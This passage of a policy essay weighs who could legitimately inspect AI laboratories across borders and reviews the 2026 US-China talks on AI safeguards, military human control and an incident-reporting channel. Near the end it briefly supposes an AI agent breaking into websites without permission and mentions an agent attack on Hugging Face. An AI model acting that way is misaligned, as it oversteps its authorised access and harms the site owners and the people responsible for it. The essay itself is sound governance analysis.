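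The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that state consent deserves so much moral weight. Many governments do not represent the people they sign for, and weak states often sign because a powerful one has left them little choice. In 2006, he and Robert Keohane proposed that a global institution can have a right to rule under less demanding conditions. It must respect basic human rights, do better than any realistic alternative and live up to its stated aims, and democratic states must continue to consent to it. An international body of AI inspectors might meet this standard. It might also pass Raz's test on a few questions, because inspectors could see inside companies in every country, while each government can see inside only its own.

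International inspectors would first need to get into AI laboratories. A domestic regulator can go to court if a company refuses entry, but an international inspector depends on the host government, which may regard its best AI laboratory as a military asset. Satellite pictures are no substitute for entry. An inspector who learned what a laboratory's computers were doing might also learn how to copy it, and this risk is greatest for the state with the most advanced models.

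Power is also very unequal between states. The United Nations Security Council is the closest thing to an authority that can give states orders, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A world body could therefore impose AI rules on Brazil or Kenya more easily than on the two countries with the leading developers. Even a treaty that seems to treat states equally can favour the leader. If every country has to wait four months, one that is six months ahead will still be six months ahead, and its rival may see the treaty as a way to keep it behind permanently.

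A fair vote within a state could give its rules authority over developers who disliked them, but there is no world electorate to vote on global rules. Giving each state one vote would give a citizen of Iceland as much weight as thousands of Indians, while counting every person equally would let a few large countries outvote the rest. Christiano defends majority rule within states but is sceptical about extending it to the world, partly because people in different countries have unequal stakes in what a global body decides. He prefers fair agreements between states that represent their people.

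The coordination argument therefore supports an authority above states, but only a narrow one that governments join voluntarily. Its inspections could be nearly enough to solve an assurance problem, but probably not a prisoner's dilemma between nuclear powers. Dasdan points out that even Europe's rich democracies, with common institutions above them, have restrained competition over working hours only partly and at considerable cost. Partial success could still be well worth having for AI, as the fall from 27.1% to 13.6% illustrates.

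### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that American and Chinese officials held talks on AI shortly before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. At the White House on 24 September, Xi urged safeguards and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

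The next day the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the Chinese one uses the ordinary term "AI". Neither statement commits either country to limit anything. That weekend, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

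Bessent was more specific on 10 November, when he said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such cooperation is easy to support because each country is safer if the other's tests work, and neither has to slow its AI development. Trump and Xi were to advance the dialogue when they met in Shenzhen the following week.

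After that meeting, on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes the agreement. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but no limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The same article says Xi had agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding extends an earlier idea to more operations.

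An agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI would be hard to verify. Either government could claim human involvement whether an officer approves every strike or approves a whole campaign once and lets the machines choose the targets. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Both governments would also be tempted to cheat, because an army that waits for a human decision may lose to one that doesn't. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

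Trump went further on 20 November, announcing that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ calls this a new position for him but does not report what the guardrails would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that week, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible if he will accept a bargain with Xi but not an international regulator. Such a bargain would suit both leaders because each could veto anything stricter.

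There was no sign of a binding agreement by early December. Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin had issued a joint statement on subjects such as nuclear risk and energy supplies, but The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) does not list AI among them. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami. The voluntary White House accord is no substitute for a binding agreement, because the signatories listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) are all American.

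Chris McGuire, a former official on the National Security Council, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He points out that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither is ready to settle for its present position. But he thinks talks could help each government understand the risks and trust the other somewhat more.

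The incident channel is the most useful item on the list, and it depends on national rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own major AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. He suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

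The two suggestions would produce very different channels. Triolo's trigger would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face if an American agent carried it out against a Chinese company, while Chan's might not. A low threshold gives earlier warnings but makes each government reveal more about its companies' failures. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if both governments can protect sensitive information.

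Congress has not imposed a general duty to report such incidents, so the US government could fail to warn China about a dangerous one because no company had told federal officials. A federal reporting law would help reduce that risk even if it bound no foreign developer.
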